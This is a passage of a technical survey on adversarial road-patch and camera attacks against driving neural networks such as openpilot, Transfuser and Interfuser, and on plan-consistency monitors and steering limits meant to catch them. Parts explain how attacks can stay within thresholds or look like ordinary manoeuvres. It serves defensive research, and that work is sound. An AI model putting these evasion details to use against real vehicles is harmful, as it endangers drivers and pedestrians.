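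As with steering, comparing plans made further apart in time helps. At the end of that first second, the difference from the plan made one second earlier is about 0.62 m, 25 times as large. Ordinary revisions also accumulate over a second, so the threshold has to rise too, though probably by a factor of less than 25. The planning horizon limits how far apart the plans can be, because a three-second plan made three seconds ago no longer overlaps with the current one.

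### How much plans change without an attack

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this score called Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC), which summarises the distance between successive plans over a whole dataset. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives with annotated frames every half second, four end-to-end planners scored between 0.78 m and 0.97 m at a three-second horizon. On a subset of 680 samples from turns, the planner SparseDrive scored 1.33 m at three seconds and 2.90 m at six. A more recent planner in *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) still scores 1.04 m at four seconds and 1.60 m at six on the full dataset.

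The 0.33 m of the highway attack is therefore well within ordinary variation for these planners. The comparison is rough because TPC mixes both directions. The recorded car also followed its human driver instead of the plan, so part of the measured gap may only reflect that the car had left the earlier plan. TPC is also a dataset average, and setting a threshold requires the tail of the distribution.

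NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans on recorded scenes, includes a pass/fail test of consistency called Extended Comfort. As *CodeWAM* (2026) describes it, the evaluator simulates a car following each of two successive plans and compares the motions over the shared time. The root-mean-square difference must stay within four limits:

- acceleration: 0.7 m/s²
- jerk: 0.5 m/s³
- yaw rate: 0.1 rad/s
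- yaw acceleration: 0.1 rad/s²

The highway attack would pass. It changes the acceleration by a third of its limit and, at 29 m/s, the yaw rate by about a twelfth of its limit. Even if the extra acceleration built up within half a second, the jerk would be only 0.48 m/s³.

Planners often fail the same test even when nobody is attacking them. *CodeWAM* shows two examples from bends in which two other planners exceeded a limit while the paper's own planner stayed below it at every update. These examples were hand-picked to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often planners fail. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), a planner's Extended Comfort score on simulated continuations fell from 70.6 to 32.3 after training on a wider set of scored alternatives. For a pass/fail test, that means roughly two plan pairs in three failed. Although the planner became less consistent, the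 same training raised its overall driving score from 50.8 to 56.1 and reduced collisions.

Retraining can change the signal in other ways. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared planners before and after optimisation for benchmark scores. In one planner, jitter in the planned heading more than tripled, and the average peak of planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². Peak executed acceleration along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², because the controller that tracks the plan smoothed away much of the change. In another planner, jitter fell. The developer therefore has to set the threshold again after every model update. The check should also use the plan, just as a steering check should use the desired angle, because the controller can hide changes in the plan.

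### Switching between valid plans

The most troublesome large scores occur when a planner has several good options. When a van blocks the lane, passing on either side may be safe. If one plan passes on the left and the next on the right, each with an average sideways offset of 1.2 m, the score is about 2.4 m, more than twice that of the swerve in the worked example. At a junction, switching from going to yielding produces the 4.1 m score of the braking example. Neither plan is wrong, though the switch can be uncomfortable or dangerous if it happens late.

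Many planners output several candidate paths with a score for each, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a small change in the image can reverse their order and switch the car to a different path.

MomAD, a planner by Song and colleagues, reduces such switching in two stages. It proposes 18 candidate paths, six each for turning left, going straight and turning right, and selects the one with the smallest Hausdorff distance to the previous plan. This is the largest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other. The network then combines its internal description of that candidate with those from the previous step to generate a new set of paths. During turns, this lowered TPC at three seconds from 1.33 m to 1.05 m and the collision rate from 0.98% to 0.79%. Using two earlier steps instead of one made TPC slightly worse,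 at 1.09 m.

Song and colleagues also report smoother driving in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, where the planner's decisions affect what it sees next. This is weaker evidence, because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found several faults in that benchmark's comfort measure. For instance, the measure mistakenly doubles jerk values and compares yaw rates in degrees with limits in radians.

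A monitor could use the same matching to avoid false alarms. Besides the distance to the previous chosen plan, it would compute the distance to every previous candidate and keep the smallest:

S_min(t) = min over k of S(current plan, previous candidate k)

If the planner switches from passing left to passing right, and passing right was already among the candidates, S_min stays small. S_min is large when the new path resembles none of the earlier candidates. An attack can therefore move the car onto any path the planner had considered, such as the wrong exit from a junction, without raising an alarm. Ignoring candidates with very low scores would limit this weakness.

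Some plan changes are correct even when no earlier candidate matches. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MomADv2* that planning history can mislead a planner when the driving command changes, for instance from straight on to left. Their planner reuses past plans only from moments with the same command. A monitor can likewise skip the comparison when the command changes. This is fairly safe because the command comes from navigation, so a painted road can't change it. *Not All History Helps* (2026) adds that earlier plans may also no longer fit when the car brakes, stops or restarts. Skipping the comparison then is riskier, because an attacker who can make the car brake could use this to disable the check.

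When a planner has memory, its normal plans vary less, so the check can use a tighter threshold, but a wrong plan that enters the memory can influence later ones. MomADv2 stores its planning states before the memory module corrects them, because writing corrected outputs back would compound drift.

### Monitors for action sequences in robots

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tests a monitor for the same problem in robot arms. The arms are controlled by diffusion policies, neural networks that generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The robot carries out the first few actions and then generates a new sequence, so successive sequences overlap just as driving plans do. Two samples from the same policy can differ widely when several movements would work, so comparing single sequences is not very informative.

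Their monitor, STAC, therefore compares distributions. At each step it samples a batch of action sequences and computes a statistical distance between this batch and the previous one over the time steps they share. If the policy was split between left and right and still is, the distance is small whichever one the robot carries out. STAC adds up the distances from the start of the task and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. In a simulated task of closing a box, it detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair, it detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

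The statistical comparison mattered, as a plain minimum distance between sequences did worse than other types of detector in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. A driving monitor could use the same statistical comparison if the planner can produce several trajectories for a scene, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super does, though every extra sample takes computing time.

Other parts of the method transfer less well to driving. The threshold limits false alarms to about one run in twenty if new runs resemble the calibration runs. A robot task has a definite end, but on a car journey the running total would eventually pass any threshold, so a car would need a fixed window. In the box task, the alarm came after 7 to 15 seconds on average, which is far too late for a car that can reach the lane line in 2.5 seconds.

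STAC also detected only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, such as by steadily drifting away from its target. To catch these failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which answers questions about video, and asked it whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two methods detected 93% of failures. One of the vision-language models took 14 seconds on average to answer, so a car would need a much faster check.

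### Painted lines in CARLA

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor and colleagues added black lines to the road in the CARLA simulator and tested camera-only models on them at 10 frames a second. The models output steering, acceleration and brake directly, so there are no plans to compare, but the results show how a misled model behaves over a whole manoeuvre.

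Right turns were the most vulnerable. In one example, the model steered +0.58 (to the right) without the lines and −0.18 with them, and the car crashed. In an ordinary left turn, the same model steered −0.24. After tracing which parts of the image drove the decision, the researchers suspect that the network responded to the lines as if they were a kerb. The outputs with the lines were therefore plausible steering values, roughly what the model would produce on a different road.

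In two of the three scenarios, total steering over the run was almost the same for normal drives, failed attacks and successful attacks. On the straight road, the car left its path and the model steered back, so the errors partly cancelled. In the left turn, a successful attack also changed the throttle, and the car got further along its route than it should have. This error would appear mainly in the along-road part of a plan-overlap score, where the threshold has to be loose.

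Another attack aimed to hijack the car at a three-way junction by leading it into a different exit without a collision or any other infraction. Success rates for the six combinations of original and target route ranged from 0% (straight to left) to 25.9% (right to straight). The attack was designed to reproduce the steering from a normal drive along the target route, so a successful hijack looks like an ordinary manoeuvre from the outputs alone. But the navigation command still gave the original route, so a check that compares the plan's direction with the command could catch the hijack without any history.

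### Transfuser and Interfuser under camera attacks

Transfuser and Interfuser, the two policies that Sahu and colleagues attacked, are more capable. They use lidar (laser distance measurement) as well as cameras, and they output waypoints. The three attacks changed only the camera images. One blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third made small changes to the pixels to add false "ghost" objects.

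The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The table shows this score and the average distance from the lane centre for the blur and for the stronger versions of the other two attacks.

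| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser score | Transfuser offset | Interfuser score | Interfuser offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 100 | 0.23 m | 74 | 0.14 m |
| Blur | all | 0.13 | 1.47 m | 1.5 | 5.13 m |
| Blur | every 4th | 18 | 0.13 m | 26 | 0.10 m |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 0.22 m | 70 | 0.19 m |
| Ghost objects | all | 5.4 | 0.26 m | 50 | 0.19 m |
| Ghost objects | every 4th | 22 | 0.15 m | 35 | 0.13 m |
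| Ghost objects | every 11th | 60 | 0.16 m | 42 | 0.10 m |
| Interference | all | 0.26 | 1.04 m | 60 | 0.11 m |
| Interference | every 4th | 100 | 0.17 m | 13 | 0.26 m |
| Interference | every 11th | 22 | 0.19 m | 100 | 0.11 m |

Continuous blur lowered Transfuser's score by more than 99% and Interfuser's by 98%. Transfuser had eleven collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Under continuous interference, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 m.

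The other rows are hard to rank. All runs used a single 1,130 m route, and the simulation is partly random. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and some attacked runs scored higher. One infraction lowers a perfect score by 20 to 50 points, so one collision can account for the difference between 60 and 100. There is good evidence that these attacks can be severe, but the table doesn't support finer comparisons between them.

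With blur on every fourth frame, Transfuser never left its lane and kept a small lane offset, but it had three collisions. It must have hit two vehicles and one pedestrian, because its penalty was 0.18 (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5). The small offset is typical of the table, where the cars stayed about as close to the lane centre as they did without an attack, or closer, in all but three of the continuous attacks.

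A car that hits something in its own lane has often failed to change its plan. The correct response to a pedestrian is an abrupt new plan with a high overlap score, while a model that fails to detect the pedestrian keeps a plan that matches the last one. In that case, the check flags nothing when the policy makes its worst mistake. Sahu and colleagues don't report the waypoints over time, so it is unclear how many of the collisions happened this way.

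As with steering jumps, an intermittent attack could show up repeatedly. If it hits every fourth frame, half of all comparisons pair a clean frame with an attacked one. A continuous attack, the most damaging type for the blur, would create such pairs only when it starts and stops.

### Detecting the attack in the images instead

AD², a detector from Sahu and colleagues, avoids these problems because it uses the camera images rather than the plan. It checks whether overlapping camera views agree and whether successive images are consistent, so it can flag a blurred frame whether or not the plan changed. It is also fast, taking 0.16 ms per decision on a GPU.

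The detector made no errors in a test that included 1,780 clean samples. If those samples were independent, this result would support a false-alarm rate below about 0.17% per frame, with 95% confidence. At 20 Hz, that still allows up to about 120 falsely flagged frames an hour, so the test is too small to show that drivers would find the detector acceptable. The samples also came from a single route, and Sahu and colleagues did not connect the detector to a driving car.

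Training on the specific attacks seems to have been essential. Without it, a method that only looked for unusual images partly separated the blurred images from the clean ones, but it did not separate those with ghost objects or interference.

A line painted on the road is a real object, so overlapping cameras show it consistently and it moves through successive frames as a road marking should. An attack that uses one would therefore probably not produce the inconsistencies that AD² was designed to find, and any sign of the attack would have to come from the plan or from a source that doesn't depend on the road surface.

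## Steering and acceleration limits enforced in the vehicle

Cars with lane centering already check every command against fixed limits before it reaches the steering or the brakes. The limits cap the size of a command, how fast it may change, or both. Besides the command itself, the check uses at most the previous command and the car's speed, and never the camera image.

### Clipping, blocking and raising an alarm

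Suppose a policy asks for steering that would cause a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s², and the limit is 3 m/s². The vehicle can respond in three ways:

- Clipping replaces the command with the nearest permitted one, here 3 m/s².
- Blocking discards the command. The steering receives nothing new, so the system needs a rule for what happens next, such as keeping the last valid command or handing control to the driver.
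- Raising an alarm informs the driver or another part of the software, but leaves the command as it is.

Clipping a steering command to the limit works well on a sharp bend, where a command slightly over the limit is usually almost right. It is a weak defense against an attack, because the car still steers the wrong way, as hard as the limit allows. Blocking the command prevents this, but it also blocks correct steering when the road requires a lot of it. comma.ai accepts this drawback because a driver is supposed to be watching. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* argues that for a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option".

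That argument holds only if the driver reacts quickly. If the steering suddenly straightened on a bend of 500 m radius at 29 m/s, the car would accelerate towards the outside of the lane at 1.7 m/s² and reach the lane line in about 0.9 s.

Systems can combine these responses, for example by clipping each command and raising an alarm if clipping continues for half a second.

### The firmware checks in openpilot

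openpilot applies its limits twice. The driving software clips its own commands, and a separate device called panda checks them again on their way to the car. Panda is comma.ai's interface to the car's internal network. It has its own microcontroller with a small safety program, which doesn't depend on the neural network.

For speed control, Chen and colleagues give the permitted acceleration range as +2 to −3.5 m/s², which they describe as a conservative choice based on ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control. Panda doesn't run in simulation, so they rebuilt its check in software to block commands outside the range from reaching the simulated car. On Toyotas, acceleration commands from openpilot's own software have been at most 1.5 m/s², so a command above 2 m/s² would point to a software fault.

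An attack that makes the car accelerate at the maximum 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds adds 5 m/s to its speed and 6.25 m to the distance it covers, which is enough to cause a collision in heavy traffic. The braking limit makes false braking less severe but also prevents openpilot from making an emergency stop. From 29 m/s, a car needs 120 m to stop at the 3.5 m/s² limit and 53 m at 8 m/s². openpilot leaves hard braking to the driver and the car's own emergency braking system.

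comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take over immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The steering limits follow from the second requirement, and how openpilot enforces them depends on the kind of command a car accepts.

Many cars take steering commands as torque. On Toyotas that do, openpilot has typically let the torque rise by 15 units per 10 ms step up to a maximum of 1,500, so full torque takes a second to build up. These limits don't directly limit the steering angle, because the same torque turns the wheels by different amounts at different speeds.

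Other cars accept a steering angle. For these, openpilot used to cap how many degrees the angle could change per command, with a lower cap at higher speeds. For one group of Toyotas, the caps limited lateral jerk when steering further into a turn to about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph and up to about 4 m/s³ at lower speeds. In 2025, *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced limits on lateral acceleration and jerk that are the same at all speeds. comma.ai applied them first to the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y and planned to move its other angle-controlled cars to them soon afterwards.

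Since openpilot is open source, owners can install modified versions. comma.ai bans these versions and their users from its servers if the versions disable the "excessive actuation checks" or change the safety code without passing the full set of safety tests.

### Limits in ISO 11270 and UN Regulation 79

*Safety* cites ISO 11270 and ISO 15622 as the standards behind openpilot's actuator limits. ISO 11270 covers lane-keeping assistance on highways. According to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the lateral acceleration that the system causes "shall not exceed" 3 m/s², and the lateral jerk "should" stay within 5 m/s³ as a moving average over half a second. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so only the acceleration limit is mandatory. ISO has marked ISO 11270 for revision.

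The standard also requires that the driver be able to override the system at any time, including by turning the steering wheel. When the system goes from active to stand-by, its steering must fade out smoothly, so a check that cut the steering off immediately at the first alarm would break the standard.

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, has similar limits, commonly given as 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for lateral jerk. The *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* entry in Criticality Metrics, a catalogue of driving-safety measures, lists 0.5 g/s for the regulation, or 4.9 m/s³, which agrees with the jerk limit. The entry also gives 0.1 g/s (about 1 m/s³) as a target for safe driving in curves. It rates the validity of lateral jerk as low for use during driving, which is a reason not to treat a breach of the limit as proof of danger.

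Averaging over half a second makes the jerk limit looser than it looks. Lateral acceleration may change by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half second, but it may do so in a single step. The fastest swerve within both limits therefore goes straight to 2.5 m/s², stays there for half a second and then goes to 3 m/s². By then the car has moved 0.31 m sideways and is drifting at 1.25 m/s, so from t = 0.5 s

y(t) = 0.31 + 1.25·(t − 0.5) + 1.5·(t − 0.5)²

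The car deviates 1 m sideways after 0.88 s. *Safety* gives almost the same figure, 0.9 s of maximum actuation. By the same formula, the car covers the 0.735 m to a highway lane line in 0.76 s. After 2.5 s, the reaction time that the road-patch studies assume, it would be 8.8 m to the side, which is more than two highway lanes. The limits therefore give an alert driver with hands on the wheel a chance to intervene, but they are far too loose for a driver who needs 2.5 s to react.

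The gradual attack described earlier, which builds up over one second, needs only 12% of the ISO acceleration limit and 7% of the recommended maximum jerk.

These limits correspond to very different steering angles at different speeds. The table uses the bicycle model with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 15.

| Speed | Steering-wheel angle at 3 m/s² | Change per 10 ms step at 5 m/s³ |
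| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 70° | 1.16° |
| 20.1 m/s (45 mph) | 17° | 0.29° |
| 29 m/s (65 mph) | 8.3° | 0.14° |

The cars that Sato and colleagues studied limit steering changes to 0.25° per step. This limit stays just within the jerk figure at 45 mph, but at 65 mph it allows 9.1 m/s³, almost twice that figure.

The kinematic model overestimates a car's response at high speed because real tyres slip slightly even in gentle turns. openpilot's settings for Toyotas equate 7.5° per second at the steering wheel with a jerk of about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph, roughly half of what the kinematic model gives. The real jerk at 65 mph would therefore be lower than 9.1 m/s³, perhaps close to the ISO figure.

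### Validators in Autoware

Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, also runs checks at stages before the final command. Its planning validator tests every planned trajectory before the controller receives it. The tests cover curvature, acceleration, steering angle and steering rate, and whether the trajectory starts close enough to the car. The user can choose whether the validator passes on a failed trajectory and reports an error, withholds it, or resends the last valid one.

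Resending the last valid trajectory is a sensible compromise between clipping and blocking. The car keeps following a plan made before the problem, so it still steers through bends. This works for only a few seconds, because the old plan doesn't account for a pedestrian who has just stepped out, and the plan eventually ends.

Autoware's control validator compares the controller's predicted path for the car with the planned trajectory and reports an error if they are too far apart. It can catch a controller that fails to follow its plan. If the plan itself leads smoothly out of the lane and the controller follows it well, the validator reports nothing because the two paths agree.

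Some vehicles also have limits in the hardware that turns software commands into steering and pedal movements. *ULC UserGuide RevA06*, the manual for one such drive-by-wire controller, has sections on limits for acceleration, deceleration, jerk, lateral acceleration and angular acceleration. Limits at this level apply regardless of which software sends the command.

### What a rate limit does to a single bad frame

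Rate limits are very effective against an error that lasts one camera frame. With the limit of 0.25° per control step, the steering wheel can turn at most 1.25° before the next frame, even if the desired angle jumps to 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that this moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 mm at 45 mph.

The bicycle model gives the same result with the wheelbase and steering ratio from the table:

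- Road-wheel angle: 1.25° / 15 = 0.083°, or 0.00145 radians.
- Curvature: 0.00145 / 2.7 = 0.00054 per metre.
- Lateral acceleration at 20.1 m/s: 20.1² × 0.00054 = 0.22 m/s².
- Sideways movement in 50 ms: ½ × 0.22 × 0.05² = 0.00027 m, or about 0.3 mm.

This calculation assumes that the steering wheel is at 1.25° for the whole frame, but it reaches that angle in five steps, which reduces the movement to about 0.12 mm. Without the limit, a 90° turn of the steering wheel would require almost 16 m/s² of lateral acceleration, more than the tyres can provide.

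The 0.3 mm figure covers only the 50 ms of the attacked frame. When the next frame arrives, the steering wheel is still turned, and returning it to center at the same rate takes another 50 ms. After that, the car points about 0.03° off its original direction and drifts sideways at roughly 1 cm per second. Lane centering corrects this easily if the following frames are clean.

If they aren't, the limit provides much less protection. The rate limit lets the steering wheel reach 1.25° within a single frame. At 45 mph, holding that angle for 2.5 seconds moves the car 0.68 m sideways, more than twice the 0.285 m that counts as a successful attack on a local road.

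### Commands within the limits that leave the lane

A steering limit does not depend on where the lane is. A command for 1.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration to the left is correct at 29 m/s on a left-hand bend of 500 m radius, but takes the car off a straight road. The command is within the limit in both cases, so a road patch can push a car out of its lane without breaking any limit.

Limits tight enough to stop the attack would also keep the car from following ordinary highway bends. At 29 m/s, a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² allows bends with a radius down to 280 m. Stopping an attack that needs only 0.24 m/s² would require a limit below that, and the car then couldn't follow any bend with a radius under about 3,500 m.

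The fixed limit also protects unevenly in bends. On the left-hand bend above, the car needs 1.7 m/s² to stay in its lane, so a limit of 3 m/s² in either direction lets its acceleration change by only 1.3 m/s² towards the inside but by 4.7 m/s² towards the outside. Limiting the difference from the acceleration the road requires would protect both sides equally and could be much tighter. However, this check needs the road's curvature, and the attacker can change a curvature value that comes from the camera.

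### Learned steering attacks within preset limits

In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested how much damage a bounded steering error can do. Their attacker added a small value to the victim's steering commands but could not change the throttle or brakes. In the CARLA simulator, the victim's car drove on a freeway at 16 m/s and had 180 steps of 0.1 s to overtake six vehicles travelling at 6 m/s. The attacker tried to cause a side collision with one of them.

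One of the two drivers tested was CARLA's Autopilot, a modular system that plans waypoints from a map and follows them with a PID controller, a standard feedback controller that steers against any deviation from the path. The other was an end-to-end neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error) to turn images into steering and throttle. Neither driver had any collisions without an attack, and the end-to-end driver passed 5.96 of the six vehicles on average.

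For the end-to-end driver, the steering value s at each step is a mix of the new request q and the previous steering value:

s(t) = (1 − α)·(q(t) + p(t)) + α·s(t−1)

Here α sets how much of the previous value remains, and p is the attacker's perturbation, which must stay between −b and b. Wu, Zhou and colleagues call b the attack budget, and b = 1 matches the steering's mechanical limit. The attacker was a neural network trained to do nothing until the car was next to another vehicle. Its input came from an extra camera on the roof or, in a less conspicuous version, a motion sensor hidden in the car.

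With the full budget, the camera-based attack reduced the end-to-end driver's reward by about 84%. The reward is a combined score for following the path, speed and safety. Almost all the collisions happened at the first vehicle the driver tried to pass. The attack became much less effective as the budget fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

To compare the drivers, the researchers ran ten simulations for each budget from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They measured attack effort as the average perturbation per step:

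| Result | Modular driver | End-to-end driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort above which most attacks caused a side collision | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Average time to collision in successful attacks | 1.14 s | 0.87 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |

The modular driver also stayed closer to its path when the effort was low. Wu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the PID controller, which corrects each deviation immediately. They suggest that the end-to-end driver sometimes gives up precision for speed because its training rewarded several goals at once. Both average times are shorter than 1.25 s, which they cite as the fastest human reaction time in complex real conditions.

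The limits in this experiment are far looser than those in a production car. A steering value of 1 means an angle of 70°. If this is the angle of the front wheels, as in CARLA's vehicle model, the ISO limit of 3 m/s² at 16 m/s corresponds to about 1.8°, or 2.6% of the range. Attacks began to succeed reliably at around 20 times that level, not counting the driver's own corrections. The experiment shows that limits set at the mechanical range of the steering don't prevent collisions, but it provides little evidence about limits like openpilot's.

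It also matters where the attacker introduces the error. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that someone who gained access to the car during maintenance could inject steering errors through its internal network or with electromagnetic interference. *Less is More* (2024) calls direct manipulation of a driving agent's actions typically unrealistic because it requires higher privileges. When the error enters after the driving policy, the policy still has a correct view of the road and steers against the attack, whereas a road patch that changes the detected lane makes the controller accurately follow a false path. The modular driver's advantage in this experiment would therefore probably shrink or disappear against a patch, although false lane lines would not mislead a driver that takes its path from a map, as this one did.

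Retraining the end-to-end driver under attack improved its driving during attacks but worsened its driving without them. Adding a second part to the network to handle attacks avoided this but still required knowing the attacker's strategy in advance.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is closer to the road-patch case. It tested adversarial patches on complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, without changing the agents' code. Some patches made the neural network predict the wrong steering or an unnecessary stop, but in some agents a PID controller or a GPS-based rule overruled the prediction. A feedback controller can overrule a wrong prediction only if part of its input is still correct. The GPS-based rule meets this condition because a patch on the road doesn't change the satellite signal.

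## Road patches that move a car out of its lane gradually

The dirty road patch (DRP) attack, which Sato and colleagues designed and tested on openpilot, places a printed patch that resembles dirt on the road. The patch makes a lane detector detect bent lane lines, and the controller steers the car along them.

### Stickers and projected lines

In a 2019 precursor to this attack, researchers at Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them as if they were a lane line. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, describe a similar experiment in which several small stickers led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane. In another experiment, researchers misled a Model S by projecting false lines from a drone at night.

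Carmakers intend lane centering for roads with lane lines, where a few stickers have much less effect because the two real lines are also visible. Sato and colleagues tested this by drawing a solid white line into images of marked roads and keeping the most effective placement. The line pushed the car out of its lane in 54% of scenarios when confined to a 36 m stretch, but in only 2.5% when confined to 12 m. Tencent's stickers covered less than 5 m.

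### Why each frame depends on the last

Because of the rate limit, one attacked frame can move the car at most 0.3 mm, so the attack has to work on many frames in a row. If the patch bends the detected lane to the left, the car steers slightly left, and the next image shows the road from further left and at a slightly different angle. A pattern that fooled the detector from the first position may not fool it from the second, so the pattern has to work from the positions the attack moves the car to.

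Earlier attacks on image classifiers handled changes in viewpoint by optimising a pattern for many random shifts and angles. Sato and colleagues instead simulated the car's response. They started from a recording of an ordinary drive, used the bicycle model to calculate where each steering command would take the car, and transformed the recorded images to match the new position.

They could not optimise the steering angle directly. The usual method needs to know how a small change in each pixel changes the result, and openpilot's controller doesn't allow this calculation. They used the bend of the desired path instead, because the controller steers along that path. In simplified form, the quantity is

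B = Σ over frames t, Σ over distances d, of ρₜ′(d)

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d in frame t, and ρₜ′(d) is its slope. A large positive B means the path leans left in many frames and at many distances. An attack that steers the car to the right makes B as negative as possible. Another term keeps the pattern faint.

This objective rewards leaving the lane as fast as possible and does not favour smooth steering, which affects how easily a check would detect the published attack.

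### Results on recorded drives

The main experiment used 40 ten-second clips from comma2k19, a public dataset of human driving recorded in a Toyota RAV4 in California. Half the clips were from highways and half from local roads. Sato and colleagues attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The patches used only shades of grey and left the real lane lines visible.

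At the faintest of three settings, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, and the successful attempts took 0.903 s on average. At the two stronger settings, it succeeded in every scenario, in just under 0.89 s on average. An attempt counted as a success only if it took no more than 2.5 s.

The comparison with two simpler attacks shows how much the simulated car movement contributes:

| Length of the area used | Road patch | Pattern optimised for one frame | Solid white line |
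| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The single-frame method used the same lane-bending objective but replaced the simulated drive with random shifts and angles. It never succeeded with a 12 m patch, whereas the full method succeeded in two thirds of the scenarios.

The patches also worked when the car didn't drive as expected. When the car was 1 m from its expected position on average, 95% of attacks still succeeded. When it started almost at the edge of its lane, at least 88% did. Patches designed for older openpilot versions succeeded in 90% of scenarios for version 0.6.6 and 100% for version 0.5.9. A patch designed for one version worked on another 63% of the time, so an attacker who doesn't know the exact software would succeed considerably less often.

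All these figures come from recorded images with a digitally inserted patch, and the kinematic bicycle model simulated the car's motion. That model overestimates how sharply a car responds at highway speed, so the real times would probably be somewhat longer.

Sato and colleagues tried to stop the attacks by cleaning up the image first, using five methods that included blurring and JPEG compression. Whenever a method was mild enough for the car to stay in its lane in every normal scenario, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded.

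The patches did not alarm drivers much either. In an online survey of 100 people with driving experience, fewer than 25% said they would take over when shown the most visible pattern one second before the car would leave its lane. At 2.5 seconds before, fewer than 15% said they would take over for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a plain patch without dirt.

### A miniature road, a simulator and a real car

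Three further experiments each tested a different part of the attack outside the recordings.

Sato and colleagues tested whether a printed patch works through a real camera by printing a road and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and pointing openpilot's camera device at them. Without the patch, openpilot commanded a steering angle of 0.9° to the right. With it, openpilot commanded 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° expected from the design. The angle stayed between 20° and 25° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux (roughly sunset to midday on overcast days), and between 23° and 26° from 45 camera positions.

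The second experiment ran openpilot 0.6.6 in LGSVL, a driving simulator with its own physics engine. The car drove at 65 mph on a highway beside a concrete barrier, and at 45 mph on a local road with a truck approaching in the opposite lane. With the patch, it started from 18 positions, ten times each, and always hit the barrier or the truck. The attack took 0.97 s on average to succeed on the highway and 1.36 s on the local road. Without the patch, the car deviated by less than 2 cm on average.

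In the third experiment, a 2019 Toyota Camry drove at about 28 mph on a little-used dead-end road with cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. Sato and colleagues replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence recorded in the simulator during an attack, rather than putting a patch on the road. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five with its side, and in none of the ten normal runs. This shows that a production car can follow a false lane into a collision, but not that a patch on a real road would produce the false lane.

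No experiment combined a full-size patch on a road with a moving car. Sato and colleagues attribute this to safety and to a lack of access to a private test site. Openpilot also would not engage below 28 mph on the Camry. All the evidence comes from one system, which is another major limit. The researchers could not test Tesla's or GM's software. They expect it to be vulnerable, but only because it probably relies on similar neural networks.

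Liang and colleagues repeated the attack with openpilot in LGSVL. Two of the lead researchers on the original study took part, so the replication is not independent. The car moved more than 1 m to the side, then steered back into its lane by itself after passing the patch. With dirt allowed on 50% or 30% of the patch's pixels, the car left its lane. With 10%, it stayed in its lane but drove less steadily.

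### The attack in lane lines, desired steering and actuated steering

A check can read three signals in a system like openpilot 0.7.0, and the attack looks different in each.

The detected lane lines are clearly bent, but they bend in the same direction. In the miniature test, both curved to the left. In one frame of an approach to the patch, Liang and colleagues found that the left line, the right line and the predicted path all leaned the same way. Checking the lane width or comparing the lines with the path would therefore probably reveal little. The network's confidence in the lines also fell before the car deviated, but this only made the planner rely more on the predicted path, which was bent too. Comparing the lines with those in earlier frames is more promising, as long as the bend appears quickly.

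The desired steering angle changes by far the most, from 0.9° right to 24.5° left at the steering wheel, a difference of 25.4°. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 15, an angle of 24.5° would cause a lateral acceleration of 8.9 m/s² at 29 m/s. This is almost three times the ISO limit of 3 m/s², so a simple cap on the desired angle would flag it. At the Camry's speed of 28 mph, the same angle causes only about 1.7 m/s², so such a cap would not flag it.

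The rate limit spreads this change over about a second, so the actuated steering rises steadily without any jump.

| Signal | Effect of the published patch | Would it show a jump? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane lines | Both lines bend the same way | Probably, if the bend appears within a few frames |
| Desired steering | 24.5° left instead of 0.9° right | Very likely, unless it builds up over about 2 s |
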